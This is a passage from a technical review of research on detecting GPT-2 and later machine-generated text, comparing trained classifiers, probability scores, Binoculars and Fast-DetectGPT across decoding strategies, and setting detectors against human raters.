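OpenAI approached detection from the other end, starting with the simplest methods. Its baseline was logistic regression on TF-IDF counts of single words and word pairs. The human texts came from WebText, the collection of web pages on which GPT-2 trained, which avoids the genre differences in GLTR's tests. Clark, Radford and Wu, who wrote the notes accompanying the code, give these accuracies:

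| GPT-2 size | Untruncated | Top-k, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 345 million | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 762 million | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 74.3% | 92.7% |

Larger models were harder to detect, especially without truncation. But at every size, top-k text was easier to detect than untruncated text, by 6 to 18 points in the table. Truncation therefore cancelled most of the benefit an adversary would get from using a larger model, even though people use it to get better writing.

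Clark and colleagues traced part of the difference to top-k text having too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. A plausible reason is that hundreds of names could fit at a given point in a story, each with a small probability, while "he" and "she" are nearly always among the forty most probable words. Cutting the list to those forty would remove most of the names and shift their probability to the pronouns. The story with the repeated name in the GLTR study shows the opposite pattern, but one text can easily differ from the average that a word-counting detector picks up.

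The cue is also less reliable on short or fine-tuned output. For documents of 500 characters, about a long paragraph, the baseline's accuracy was around 15% lower. When Clark and colleagues ran it on output from the largest GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, accuracy on top-k text fell from 92.7% to 70.2%. They estimate that about half of the fall came from the shorter length of reviews, which leaves roughly 11 points for other differences such as vocabulary and subject.

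OpenAI's other simple method was a threshold on total probability. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports 83 to 85% accuracy for this method on top-k text. The notes by Clark and colleagues report 81.8% when GPT-2 is used to detect its own text. Both results are below the word-count baseline, probably because a total, like GLTR's average probability, hides the few unusual words.

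Whether GPT-2 text is more or less probable than human text depends on the decoder. Top-k text is more probable, while untruncated text is less probable. To illustrate with invented numbers in the same order as the finding, suppose average surprisal is 2.4 for top-k passages, 3.0 for human passages and 3.4 for untruncated ones. A detector that labels anything below 2.7 as machine-written separates top-k text from human text. But it labels untruncated text as human, and that text is even further from the threshold than real human text.

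### The RoBERTa detector and its transfer

OpenAI's most accurate detector was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture that was trained for longer and on more data. It recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* also reports that accuracy rises with the length of the text and passes 90% at around 100 tokens, or about 70 English words.

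Before settling on training data, the team tested how well a detector trained on one kind of GPT-2 text worked on another. They generated twelve kinds of text by combining four model sizes with three decoding strategies: untruncated sampling, top-k with k = 40, and nucleus sampling with p drawn at random between 0.8 and 1 for each text. Training on each kind and testing on all twelve produces a 12-by-12 matrix of accuracies, and its diagonal contains the results a conventional test would report.

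When detectors were tested on a different kind of text from the kind they were trained on, the choice of decoder mattered a great deal. Detectors trained on top-k text were only about 50% accurate on untruncated text. A detector that labels every text human would score exactly 50% on equal numbers of human and machine texts. One would expect this result from a network that had learned to treat overly predictable text as machine-written. RoBERTa doesn't compute GPT-2's probabilities, but it could pick up related features, such as the shortage of names.

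By contrast, a detector trained on nucleus text from the largest GPT-2 scored about 94% to 97% on all twelve kinds. This is likely in part because p was chosen at random. At p = 0.8 the generator cuts off a substantial part of the distribution, while at p = 1 it cuts off nothing, so the training set contained some texts that were more predictable than human writing and some that were less. A rule that flagged only high predictability, or only low predictability, would have failed on part of the training data. Detectors trained on a larger model's output generally worked on output from smaller models, but those trained on a smaller model's output did worse on larger models.

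The matrix shows that training on a broader range of examples can remove a large transfer failure without any change to the network. OpenAI took this broader approach with the detectors it released, training them on a mixture of untruncated and nucleus samples. Ippolito and colleagues also found that detectors trained on top-k text transfer poorly to text from other decoders.

The successful tests still cover a narrow range of texts. Every machine text in the matrix came from GPT-2, and every human text came from WebText, a single collection of web pages. A cue that separates WebText from all twelve kinds of GPT-2 output could still be an artifact of how the two were stored or formatted, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy later found that this detector's scores are sensitive to line breaks.

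OpenAI also considered 95% too low for the detector to work on its own. For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-generated and the detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine text, it correctly flags 95 machine-generated posts but also flags 495 human ones. Only about 16% of the flagged posts are then machine-generated.

### Is a generator its own best detector?

OpenAI's results conflict with the GROVER paper's main recommendation. When the team fine-tuned RoBERTa and a GPT-2 model of similar size to detect GPT-2's text, RoBERTa was consistently better. Zellers and colleagues had found that a left-to-right generator beat BERT, a two-way network closely related to RoBERTa. They argued that developers should release strong generators because defenders need them, but a RoBERTa detector needs only samples of a generator's output.

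Differences in training data explain part of the disagreement. GROVER was trained on the same news collection as the generator whose text it had to detect. BERT had been trained mostly on books and Wikipedia, and the team gave it only 50,000 extra steps of training on news. GPT-2, also tested as a detector, had the same architecture as GROVER but was trained on less news. Its accuracy on Mega's text was 9 points lower than that of the GROVER model of the same size, which suggests that much of GROVER's lead came from familiarity with the subject matter.

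RoBERTa's training data, however, included both news and a public imitation of WebText, so RoBERTa had already been trained on text relevant to OpenAI's test, an advantage BERT lacked in the GROVER test. GPT-2 had been trained on similar text too, so RoBERTa's remaining advantage may come from its ability to use the words on both sides of each position.

The number of training examples may also matter. GROVER's detectors had 5,000 machine-written articles to learn from, while OpenAI's public dataset contains 250,000 texts for each combination of model size and decoder. With 250,000 examples, a network can learn which words a generator avoids. With 5,000, it relies more on what it learned in pretraining, which gives an advantage to a network closely related to the generator.

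The probability thresholds also cast doubt on the idea that a generator is always the best detector of its own text. Larger GPT-2 models were better at detecting untruncated machine text. But Clark and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2 detected top-k text from the largest as well as the largest did, and that the largest was rather poor at detecting text from the smallest. The GROVER result therefore seems specific to a detector with few examples and closely matched training data.

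### What happens when the training corpus changes

Both teams mostly tested their detectors on the same kind of writing they had used for training. To vary the kind of writing systematically, Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019), in *Real or Fake?*, trained separate text generators on fiction (Books), news articles (CCNews) and Wikipedia, then trained a detector on each generator's output and the matching human text.

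The task was harder than labelling a whole article. A person had written at least 120 of the 160 tokens in every passage, and in the machine class a generator using top-k sampling with k = 10 supplied the remaining 20 or 40. The table gives the accuracy of one detector architecture with different training and test corpora.

| Trained on | Tested on Books | Tested on CCNews | Tested on Wikipedia |
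|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 91.7% | 63.5% | 59.1% |
| CCNews | 60.6% | 88.4% | 65.5% |
| Wikipedia | 70.9% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| All three | 90.4% | 88.5% | 80.9% |

Although the generator's architecture and decoder stayed the same, a detector trained on fiction was only 9 points better than guessing when tested on Wikipedia. Training on all three corpora removed nearly all of this drop in performance. As in OpenAI's matrix, training on a wider range of examples worked well, but only for conditions that the training set covered.

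Changing the corpus changed both the human text and the test generator's training data, so the table doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar human writing from that of unfamiliar machine errors. Changing the generator's architecture lowered scores less. On Wikipedia text, a detector trained against a small transformer scored 87.9% on that kind of generator and 86.5% on a convolutional network, which processes text quite differently. A detector trained against the convolutional network scored 81.2% on the transformer.

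Simple scores did poorly in this setting. A detector that added up learned weights for individual tokens reached 56 to 60%. The log-probability of the passage under a model like the generator gave 57.1% on Books and about 51% on the other two, close to chance. These results count less against probability scores because the team computed the probability over all 160 tokens, most of which were human-written in both classes. Differences between the human openings probably hid the signal from the last few words.

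Bakhtin and colleagues also used OpenAI's collection of GPT-2 texts to test a detector trained on all three corpora. In this test the detector judged whole documents. It had seen neither GPT-2's output nor WebText during training.

| GPT-2 size | Top-k text | Untruncated text |
|---|---|---|
| 137 million | 93.3% | 66.0% |
| 380 million | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 762 million | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 79.2% | 61.3% |

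They conclude that matching the domain of the training data matters more than the detector's complexity, because the word-count baseline trained on GPT-2's own output did better in every row. But domain can't explain the difference between the two columns, because within each row the GPT-2 model and the kind of human text stay the same and only the decoder changes. The detector had trained only on top-k text, so the weak results in the right-hand column look like the failure in OpenAI's matrix.

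After further training on examples of each kind, the same network scored 95 to 99% on top-k text and at least 99% on untruncated text. The untruncated text, now the easier of the two, had always contained a strong signal, but the original detector had learned a different one. A follow-up, *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues, 2020), similarly found that trained detectors can reliably recognise generated text when they have access to the generator's training data, and "guardedly" so when they don't.

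*Real or Fake?* tested its detector on text that neither people nor language models would normally write. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced words in human-written passages or swapped neighbouring words. As expected, these changes made the passages less probable under the language model, but on average the detector rated the altered passages as more human than the originals. It also rated blocks of random text as more human than real writing. Changing a few names could change how the detector classified a passage.

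Bakhtin and colleagues infer that the detector had learned the regularities of generated text and not those of human text. It classified any text unlike the output of the generator it trained against as human, including gibberish. They point out that this need not be a problem if the detector's score is used only together with the language model's probabilities, since the language model already gives random text a very low probability. The detector then only has to correct the errors that remain in text to which the language model gives a high probability.

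## One model, three decoders: where people and detectors disagree

A detector that rates random text as more human than real writing judges text differently from a reader. *Human and Automatic Detection of Generated Text* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) compared people and detectors on passages from one model under three decoding strategies. People had the most trouble recognising top-k text, which the detectors recognised most accurately. The team published a revised version in 2020 as *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*.

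### Sixty datasets from one model

Ippolito and colleagues generated all the machine text with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and sampled from it in three ways: without truncation, with top-k at k = 40, and with nucleus sampling at p = 0.96. For each decoder they generated 250,000 training passages and paired them with 250,000 excerpts from the kind of web pages GPT-2 was trained on. Discarding passages shorter than 192 tokens left about 210,000 machine texts and 201,000 human texts for training, and about 4,200 machine texts and 4,000 human texts for testing. The human texts were the same for all three decoders, so differences between the results come from the machine texts.

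The team also varied how each passage began. In half of the datasets, GPT-2 wrote without a prompt. In the other half, it continued a single token taken from a web text, called a priming token, so that every human excerpt had a machine counterpart with the same first token. They used only one token because, with a long human opening, the detector would be judging how well the continuation fits the opening rather than how human the text looks.

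Finally, they cut the excerpts to ten lengths between 2 and 192 tokens. With three decoders and two ways of starting, the team had sixty datasets, and they fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT-Large on each.

### Forty possible first words

Without priming, GPT-2 computes the same first-token probabilities for every passage, so top-k sampling with k = 40 allows only forty different first tokens. The detector was nearly 90% accurate on unprimed top-k texts two tokens long, although two tokens contain almost no information about style or meaning.

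A simple rule could achieve this. Suppose a detector answers "human" if a text contains a token that the generator could not have produced at that point, and "machine" otherwise. It labels every machine text correctly, so with equal numbers of human and machine texts its accuracy is:

accuracy = ½ × (1 + f)

Here f is the share of human texts that contain such a token. An accuracy of 90% requires f = 0.8, which is plausible because web pages can open with thousands of different words. BERT does not start with a list of the forty allowed tokens, but it could easily learn one from 200,000 examples.

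With one priming token, accuracy on two-token texts fell to about 65%. The first token no longer helps, because both classes share the same first tokens. Only the second token can distinguish the classes, and the forty tokens allowed there depend on the first. Under the same rule, 65% accuracy corresponds to f = 0.3. The true share may be higher, since a detector would have to learn a separate list for each priming token and would probably miss some cases.

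Longer passages reduced the effect but didn't remove it. At 192 tokens, accuracy on top-k text was over 93% without priming and about 6 points lower with it. Priming mattered less for the other two decoders because they had far more possible first tokens without it, 3,075 for nucleus sampling and all 50,000 for untruncated sampling. Accuracy on unprimed text from these two decoders rose from 55% at two tokens to about 80% at 192.

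Testing only unprimed text would therefore have overstated how well the detector recognises top-k writing. Some of the detector's accuracy came from how the researchers started the generator, which a user could change by typing a word.

### Too many common words

Top-k text remained the easiest to detect after priming, which Ippolito and colleagues attribute to word frequency. They report that top-k sampling puts up to 80% of its probability on the 500 most common tokens, while in human text and text from the other two decoders the same share is spread over at least 1,100 different tokens.

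It is unclear how much of a passage this comparison covers. The main text describes a difference in overall word frequencies, but according to the figure's caption, the plot counts only the first token generated in each top-k passage. If the caption is right, the 80% describes what GPT-2 writes after very little context, and the imbalance could be larger or smaller later in a passage.

Clark and colleagues found a shortage of proper nouns in top-k text, which suggests that the imbalance continues beyond the first word. The generator can still use many more than forty words overall, because it chooses from a different forty in each context.

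*The Truncation Blind Spot* measures how much human writing such a cut excludes. On average across five models, 13% of human-chosen tokens fell outside the model's top 20, and 8% outside its top 50. At k = 40, a human excerpt of 192 tokens would therefore contain roughly 16 to 25 tokens that the generator couldn't have chosen at that point. In a separate analysis of 600 passages with three GPT-2 models, a cut at k = 50 excluded 24% of content-word tokens, such as nouns and verbs, but under 3% of function-word tokens, such as articles and prepositions.

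The cut-off, k, has to be very large before this cue fades. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See, Pappu and colleagues, 2019) examines 150-word stories written at many values of k by the smallest GPT-2, fine-tuned on stories from Reddit. The use of rare words depended mainly on k, and Ippolito and colleagues cite the paper for the estimate that k must be about 1,000 to match human writing. At low k, the stories had too many verbs and pronouns and too few nouns, adjectives and proper nouns. A story-writing model trained on 45 times less data was almost as repetitive as GPT-2 at the same k, which suggests that the decoder affects repetition more than the amount of training data does.

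The stories matched human ones on most of these measures when k was close to the size of the full vocabulary. But See and colleagues read the stories and found that they lacked common sense and coherence between sentences. This is an informal judgement, since they collected no human ratings, but it suggests that a generator can have nearly human word statistics and still write badly.

If missing words make text detectable, text from a decoder that excludes fewer words should be harder to detect. *The Truncation Blind Spot* tests this with rules that keep every token above a minimum probability, however many there are. For Qwen2-7B, the best of these rules lowered the AUROC of a two-feature detector by 0.14 compared with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. For the largest GPT-2, an older model, one rule cut the share of excluded human tokens from 9.2% to 6.1%, but the AUROC rose by 0.011. Missing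 words are probably a major cue for some generators, but they can't be the only one.

### Why a detector can do worse than guessing

To test transfer, Ippolito and colleagues ran each detector on text from all three decoders. These are the accuracies for primed excerpts of 192 tokens:

| Trained on | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus | Tested on untruncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 87.6% | 57.7% | 42.5% |
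| Nucleus | 78.8% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| Untruncated | 48.5% | 62.0% | 79.3% |

The version Ippolito and colleagues published in 2020 has slightly different figures. Its table gives 43.8% for the top-k detector on untruncated text and 79.1% for the nucleus detector on top-k text. The body of the paper still gives 42.5% for the worst result, a figure apparently left over from the earlier table.

In OpenAI's transfer matrix, detectors trained on top-k text scored about 50% on untruncated text, which a detector could get by labelling everything human. A score of 42.5% needs a further explanation. With equal numbers of human and machine texts:

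accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of machine texts flagged − share of human texts flagged)

For an accuracy of 42.5%, the difference in brackets is −15 points, so the detector flagged human texts as machine-generated more often than it flagged machine texts.

The detectors' average predictions confirm this. On a balanced test set, the average probability of "machine" should be about 0.5. The top-k detector averaged 0.634 on the top-k test set, 0.335 on the nucleus set and 0.182 on the untruncated set. All three sets contain the same human texts, so the fall from 0.634 to 0.182 comes entirely from the machine texts. The top-k machine texts can't have averaged more than 1, so the human texts must have averaged at least 0.27 for the whole set to average 0.634. The untruncated machine texts therefore averaged at most about 0.10, because the average for that whole set was 0.182.

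The top-k detector thus rated untruncated GPT-2 text as less machine-like than human writing. This is consistent with the detector flagging overly predictable text, since untruncated text is even less predictable than human writing. The detector trained on untruncated text had an average prediction of 0.03 on the top-k set, so it labelled nearly everything there as human and scored 48.5%.

Skewed predictions also lowered accuracy on familiar text. The top-k detector had an AUROC of 0.99 on its own kind of text but an accuracy of only 88%. If the scores for human and machine texts follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give it 95% accuracy. On the same assumption, the detector trained on untruncated text (AUROC 0.92) could reach about 84% but achieved 79%, while the nucleus detector (AUROC 0.89) could reach 81% and did. Part of the apparent difference between decoders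 therefore comes from where the threshold fell. A new threshold would help the top-k detector much less on untruncated text, because its ranking of human and machine texts seems to be reversed there.

Only the nucleus detector transferred well in both directions. Ippolito and colleagues describe nucleus sampling as a compromise between top-k and unmodified sampling. As with OpenAI's nucleus detector, a rule based only on high or only on low predictability would probably have done worse in training, so the detector may have had to learn some still unidentified feature that all three kinds of text share.

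Training on all three decoders at once didn't improve accuracy overall. In a reliability check, five detectors trained on equal shares of text from each decoder averaged 88.1% on top-k text, 74.4% on nucleus text and 72.5% on untruncated text, with a standard deviation between runs of about 1 point or less. The detector trained only on nucleus text was more accurate on nucleus and untruncated text. Shortcut learning may explain this, if the detectors relied on the easy cue in top-k text and didn't learn the others as well. The mixture also contained fewer examples from each decoder for a given total, which could also have lowered accuracy.

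### What people noticed

Ippolito and colleagues first recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Even on the longest excerpts, they were right only about half the time. More than 70% of their "definitely" answers were "definitely human", although half the texts were machine-generated. Inattention doesn't fully explain these results, since the workers passed 83% of the checks that told them which answer to select.

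The team then went through ten examples with a group of 22 university students. Each student saw the first 16 tokens of an excerpt and rated it "definitely" or "possibly" human or machine. The visible text then doubled repeatedly, up to 192 tokens, and the student could revise the answer each time. Most began with "possibly human", and they generally needed more text to settle on "machine" than on "human".

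At full length, the students were right 71.4% of the time, but accuracy ranged from 58% to 85% among the nine who judged more than 30 excerpts. The average is therefore a poor measure of what a skilled reader can do.

Some of the printed examples are machine-generated passages that at least two students caught and a detector missed. One untruncated passage starts as a comment on a broken touchscreen, mentions the police and ends by comparing Chrome OS with Windows. A nucleus passage has a headline about Alabama and a tour of Cairo, and falsely describes Atlanta as a hub of "the nation's capital". A reader has to follow the topic or know some geography to spot such errors.

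Detectors also flagged some passages that the students judged to be human. The top-k detector correctly flagged a bland top-k passage on the growing demand for art education, which the students accepted. All three detectors wrongly flagged a real article about terrorist attacks in Turkey, which the students recognised as human. The team picked these passages as illustrations, so they don't show how often each kind of error occurs.

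### How strong is the reversal?

The table compares the students with the BERT detectors on primed excerpts of 192 tokens. Each detector was trained on the decoder it is tested on.

| Decoder | BERT accuracy | BERT AUROC | Trained raters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 0.99 | 64% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 81% | 0.89 | 77% |
| Untruncated | 79% | 0.92 | 71% |

Ippolito and colleagues attribute the reversal to the different strengths of people and software. A generator restricted to probable words is less likely to misuse one, and readers quickly notice misused words and contradictions. Readers are much worse at noticing that a text slightly favours some words over others. A detector can easily measure that imbalance but is poor at recognising contradictions.

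People and detectors may also disagree because raters judge one excerpt at a time. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) argues that human evaluation doesn't penalise models for a lack of diversity. A rater can judge whether each word fits, but a shortage of rare words becomes obvious only across many texts, such as the 200,000 passages used to train a detector. The paper proposes a score that combines human judgements with the model's probabilities, so that a generator has to do well on both quality and diversity.

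The human figures come from a small sample of 75 judgements of top-k excerpts, 74 of nucleus excerpts and 87 of untruncated ones, each set matched with an equal number of judgements of human texts. If all the judgements were independent, the 13-point gap between top-k and nucleus text would be about 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, and the 7-point gap between top-k and untruncated text would be 1.3, which could well be chance. The uncertainty is larger than this because up to three students judged the same excerpt and some students judged far more than others.

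The reversal also depends on top-k text. Between nucleus and untruncated text, BERT and the students were both slightly more accurate on nucleus text, although BERT's AUROC was higher on untruncated text. The 2019 version describes the two as equally difficult for the students. It concludes that nucleus text would look significantly more human to readers than untruncated text only if p were much lower than the 0.92 to 0.98 suggested by Zellers and colleagues.

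More truncation does not always make text more convincing, either. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, the most detectable strategy was beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence instead of drawing tokens at random. Its average AUROC was 0.997. It also got the lowest human rating, 2.00 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for human text. Across 300 rated texts, quality had almost no correlation with the detector's machine score (0.097, not statistically significant). Truncation at k = 40 may remove many odd words without yet causing the repetition seen in beam search. Ippolito and colleagues tested only one value of k and one of p, while Dubois and colleagues later covered 37 decoding configurations.

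The difference between decoders is stronger evidence than agreement rates that people and detectors use different cues, because it shows that the same change in the text affects the two in opposite ways. Students and detectors agreed on 61 to 70% of excerpts, but two students agreed on only 59%, so low agreement with a detector doesn't set it apart from people. Two raters who are each right 71.4% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would also agree on 0.714² + 0.286² = 59% of texts, so the students' mistakes overlapped no more than chance would produce.

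### Does beating simple baselines require understanding?

BERT was more accurate than the simple detectors in the study. A detector that counted words was 79% accurate on top-k text, 60% on nucleus text and 59% on untruncated text. BERT's accuracy was 9 points higher on top-k text and about 20 points higher on the other two. Ippolito and colleagues infer from this that detection probably requires "complex sequence-based understanding". They also conclude that when text contains statistical irregularities, detectors will rely on them instead of learning what human readers look for. The two conclusions are compatible only if "understanding" includes the use of complicated statistical patterns.

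A large lead over simple baselines doesn't show which cues a network uses. Niven and Kao (2019) demonstrated this with BERT itself in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. In their task, a program reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two further statements links them. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people, while the best run of a model that ignores word order scored just under 60%.

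Niven and Kao then removed the claim and the reason, which made the task impossible to solve by reasoning. BERT still reached 71% from the two statements alone, largely because of words such as "not". To remove these cues, they added a copy of each problem with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that every word was equally common in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%. Its lead of 17 points had come from shallow cues, which it combined better than the simpler models did. It relied less on "not" than they did because it had learned when other words were more informative.

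BERT's lead in text detection could have a similar source. The word-count baseline gives each token a fixed weight and adds up the results. BERT can also use word pairs, typical phrases and the distance between repetitions, none of which requires following an argument. OpenAI's baseline, which also counted word pairs, outperformed BERT's result here on top-k text from a GPT-2 model of the same size and did only slightly worse on untruncated text. But OpenAI's baseline had longer documents, so the comparison isn't direct.

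Evidence from GROVER also suggests that decoders leave their main traces in word choice. In *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) generated news articles with different settings and trained classifiers to identify the setting. Across ten such tasks, a linear classifier that ignored word order averaged 47.9% and a transformer 48.7%, compared with 29.3% for guessing. Decoder settings were also easier to identify than model size. The classifiers were about 70% accurate at distinguishing three widely spaced values of p, but only about 44% accurate at distinguishing GROVER's three sizes. Guessing would give 33% in both cases.

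These results don't fully carry over to BERT. Tay and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, and these may have been unable to learn much from word order. Most of their tasks also compared machine texts with one another. The 20-point gap on nucleus and untruncated text suggests that single-word counts leave out a lot of useful information there, which may or may not relate to meaning.

The transfer results are more informative about the cues than the baselines are. The top-k detector rated untruncated text as more human than human writing, even though that text contains plenty of contradictions and changes of topic. If the detector had relied on those flaws, it should have done at least reasonably well. This is strong evidence that its main cue was statistical.

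The case is less clear for the nucleus detector, which was 78 to 81% accurate on all three decoders. It could have learned a real weakness in GPT-2's writing or another statistical trace that the decoders share. Shuffling the sentences of the test passages would help show which, because it destroys the argument but leaves the word counts unchanged. If accuracy stayed the same, the detector could hardly be relying on coherence between sentences. Another test would be to select human and machine texts with matching word frequencies, much as Niven and Kao balanced the word "not", and measure how much accuracy remains.

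## Thirty-seven decoding settings tested on one model in 2025

Ippolito and colleagues compared three decoders at one setting each. In October 2025, Dubois and colleagues tested 37 decoding settings on a newer model. They drew 2,000 English human texts at random from RAID, a benchmark for detectors whose sources include news, recipes, poems and film reviews. RAID pairs each text with a prompt that gives only its title and the kind of writing. They ran every prompt through Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, under every setting, which produced 74,000 machine texts of up to 512 tokens. They used half of the data for training and half for testing.

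### Six ways of changing the odds

One of the 37 settings was untruncated sampling. The other 36 used six methods with six values each, including temperature (0.5 to 1.3), top-k (10 to 1,000) and nucleus sampling (0.3 to 0.95).

Locally typical sampling keeps tokens in order of how close their surprisal is to the entropy, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. In the earlier cat example, a total of 0.3 would keep only "sofa", whose surprisal of 1.20 is closest to the entropy of 1.30. "Mat" would be dropped even though it is the most probable word. Eta sampling drops every token below a minimum probability, and lowers this minimum when the entropy is high.

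The last method, the repetition penalty, comes from Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*. Before a model has probabilities, it has a score x for each token. The penalty divides the score of every token that has already appeared by a number θ, and then converts the scores to probabilities as usual:

p(w) = exp(x_w ÷ θ_w) ÷ Σᵥ exp(x_v ÷ θ_v)

Here θ_w equals θ if w has already appeared and 1 if it hasn't. Suppose three words have scores of 10, 9.5 and 9, which gives them probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. If the first word is already in the text, θ = 1.05 lowers its probability to 0.39 and θ = 1.2 lowers it to 0.16. (Dividing a negative score would raise it, so a program has to multiply negative scores instead.)

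A penalty of 1.05 can have a large effect, depending on the size of a word's score. It cuts the odds of a word with a score of 20 by 61%. It also applies to "the" and to full stops once they have occurred, so after a few sentences it makes the model less likely to use most English function words.

The formula that Dubois and colleagues print for the repetition penalty would make repeated tokens more likely. It raises a repeated token's probability to the power 1/θ, which increases the probability when θ is above 1. With θ = 1.2, 0.45 becomes 0.51. This is almost certainly a misprint, since they generated the texts with a standard software library and the penalised texts repeat words much less than the others. Human texts ran for 95 words on average before the share of distinct words fell below 72%, compared with 28 words at a temperature of 0.5 and 428 with a penalty of 1.05.

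Keskar and colleagues recommended θ of about 1.2 with greedy decoding, which otherwise tends to loop. Dubois and colleagues seem to have combined the penalty with untruncated sampling, where some of the probability taken from common words goes to the unreliable tail. It is unclear how many people still use the penalty. *LZ Penalty* (2025) describes a repetition penalty as part of the standard sampler, but adds that recent frontier chat models largely don't need one.

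### Trained detectors

For the trained detectors, Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on the text from each setting and tested it on all the others. The table gives average accuracies for groups of settings.

| Trained on | Temperature below 1 | Untruncated | Temperature above 1 | Repetition penalty | Top-k | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature below 1 | 95% | 79% | 63% | 68% | 91% | 94% |
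| Untruncated | 88% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 92% | 87% |
| Temperature above 1 | 52% | 61% | 95% | 88% | 54% | 52% |
| Repetition penalty | 57% | 70% | 98% | 96% | 60% | 57% |
| Top-k | 95% | 89% | 68% | 76% | 95% | 95% |
| Nucleus | 93% | 77% | 61% | 65% | 89% | 93% |
| Mixture of all settings | 96% | 95% | 98% | 98% | 95% | 96% |

The settings fall into two groups. Low temperatures, top-k and nucleus sampling favour probable words, while high temperatures and repetition penalties favour improbable ones. A detector trained on one setting works on others in the same group but poorly on those in the other group. A detector trained at temperatures above 1 and tested below 1 scored 52%, so it flagged machine texts only 4 percentage points more often than human texts.

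Untruncated text was the best single training set, and the detector trained on it scored at least 87% on every setting. In contrast, Ippolito and colleagues found that their detector trained on untruncated text did slightly worse than guessing on top-k text. Training on the mixture removed nearly all the failures, as a broader training set had done for OpenAI in 2019.

A detector trained on a mixture of only the settings with human-like vocabulary averaged 94%, but scored 87% at temperature 1.2 and 80% at 1.3. Text at these temperatures is nonsense that no reader would mistake for human writing. Bakhtin and colleagues' detector had the same weakness with random text.

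The success of the full mixture also depended on the human texts. In a small follow-up, Dubois and colleagues replaced the human test articles from BBC News with ones from CCNews, and average accuracy fell to 72%. The machine texts were no harder than before, so the drop must come from human articles that the detector flagged as machine-generated. If it still caught about 96% of the machine texts and the two classes were the same size, it labelled only 48% of the new human articles correctly.

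Dubois and colleagues conclude that the detector had mostly overfitted to its human training texts. If so, the high accuracies in the table partly reflect RoBERTa's learned ability to recognise RAID's human sources. The follow-up can't establish which features of the BBC articles the detector responded to, because the two collections may differ in formatting as well as in writing.

### How Binoculars works

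Dubois and colleagues also tested two scores that need no training on labelled texts. The first is Binoculars, introduced in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024). Perplexity is high for any text on an unusual subject, whoever wrote it, and Binoculars is meant to correct for this.

Their example is a GPT-4 answer to a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The request makes words like "capybara" and "astrophysicist" quite predictable, but a detector sees only the answer. Its average surprisal was 2.20, well above the mean for both human and machine text, so a detector based on perplexity would classify it as human-written.

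Binoculars corrects for this by estimating how surprising the text ought to be. It uses two closely related models with the same vocabulary, usually a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Call their probabilities q and r. The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure the surprisal of each actual token under q, −ln q(x), and average it over the text.
2. At each position, compute the surprisal expected under q if r were choosing the token, −Σ r(w) ln q(w), and average this as well.
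3. Divide the first average by the second.

The second average uses the real text as context, so it rises when the subject is unusual. The capybara answer scored 0.73, which implies an expected surprisal of about 3.0. Text that scores below 0.901 counts as machine-generated.

For a numerical example, let q be the untruncated probabilities for the five words that could follow "The cat slept on the", and let r be 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02. The expected surprisal is then:

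0.50 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 1.20 + 0.12 × 1.90 + 0.06 × 2.66 + 0.02 × 3.51 = 1.22

Suppose a text has ten positions with these same predictions. The last column gives the Fast-DetectGPT score, explained below, with q as its only model.

| Words chosen at the ten positions | Average surprisal | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mat, 4 sofa, 1 floor | 1.07 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| 4 mat, 3 sofa, 1 floor, 1 roof, 1 moon | 1.49 | 1.22 | −0.9 |
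| 2 of each word | 2.01 | 1.65 | −3.4 |

The first text resembles the output of a truncated generator, and Binoculars puts it just on the machine side of the threshold. The second has a few rare words, as human text does. The third resembles the output of a generator at a very high temperature, which picks every word about equally often. Binoculars rates the third as the most human of the three because its score has no upper limit beyond which a text counts as too surprising.

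Hans and colleagues knew about this. They scored random token sequences, which averaged about 1.35, compared with about 1 for human writing. They consider this expected, since a language model would almost never produce such a sequence. They describe Binoculars as measuring how likely it is that a similar language model wrote the text. The same reasoning explains why the US Constitution, which models have largely memorised, scored 0.76, well within the machine range.

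In their tests on ordinary output, Binoculars caught over 90% of text from ChatGPT and other models while flagging only 0.01% of human text. Researchers still use it as a standard comparison. *SPADE* (2026), for example, runs it with three different pairs of models.

### How Fast-DetectGPT works

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, make a similar comparison by subtraction. At each position, the program draws thousands of alternative tokens from a model while leaving the preceding text as it is. It then compares the log-probability of the actual text with those of the alternatives:

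d = (ln p(text) − μ) ÷ σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the alternatives' log-probabilities. Human texts typically score near 0 and machine texts near 3. The older DetectGPT has to rewrite a passage about a hundred times and run the model on each version. Fast-DetectGPT can score all the alternatives from one run, which makes it about 340 times faster.

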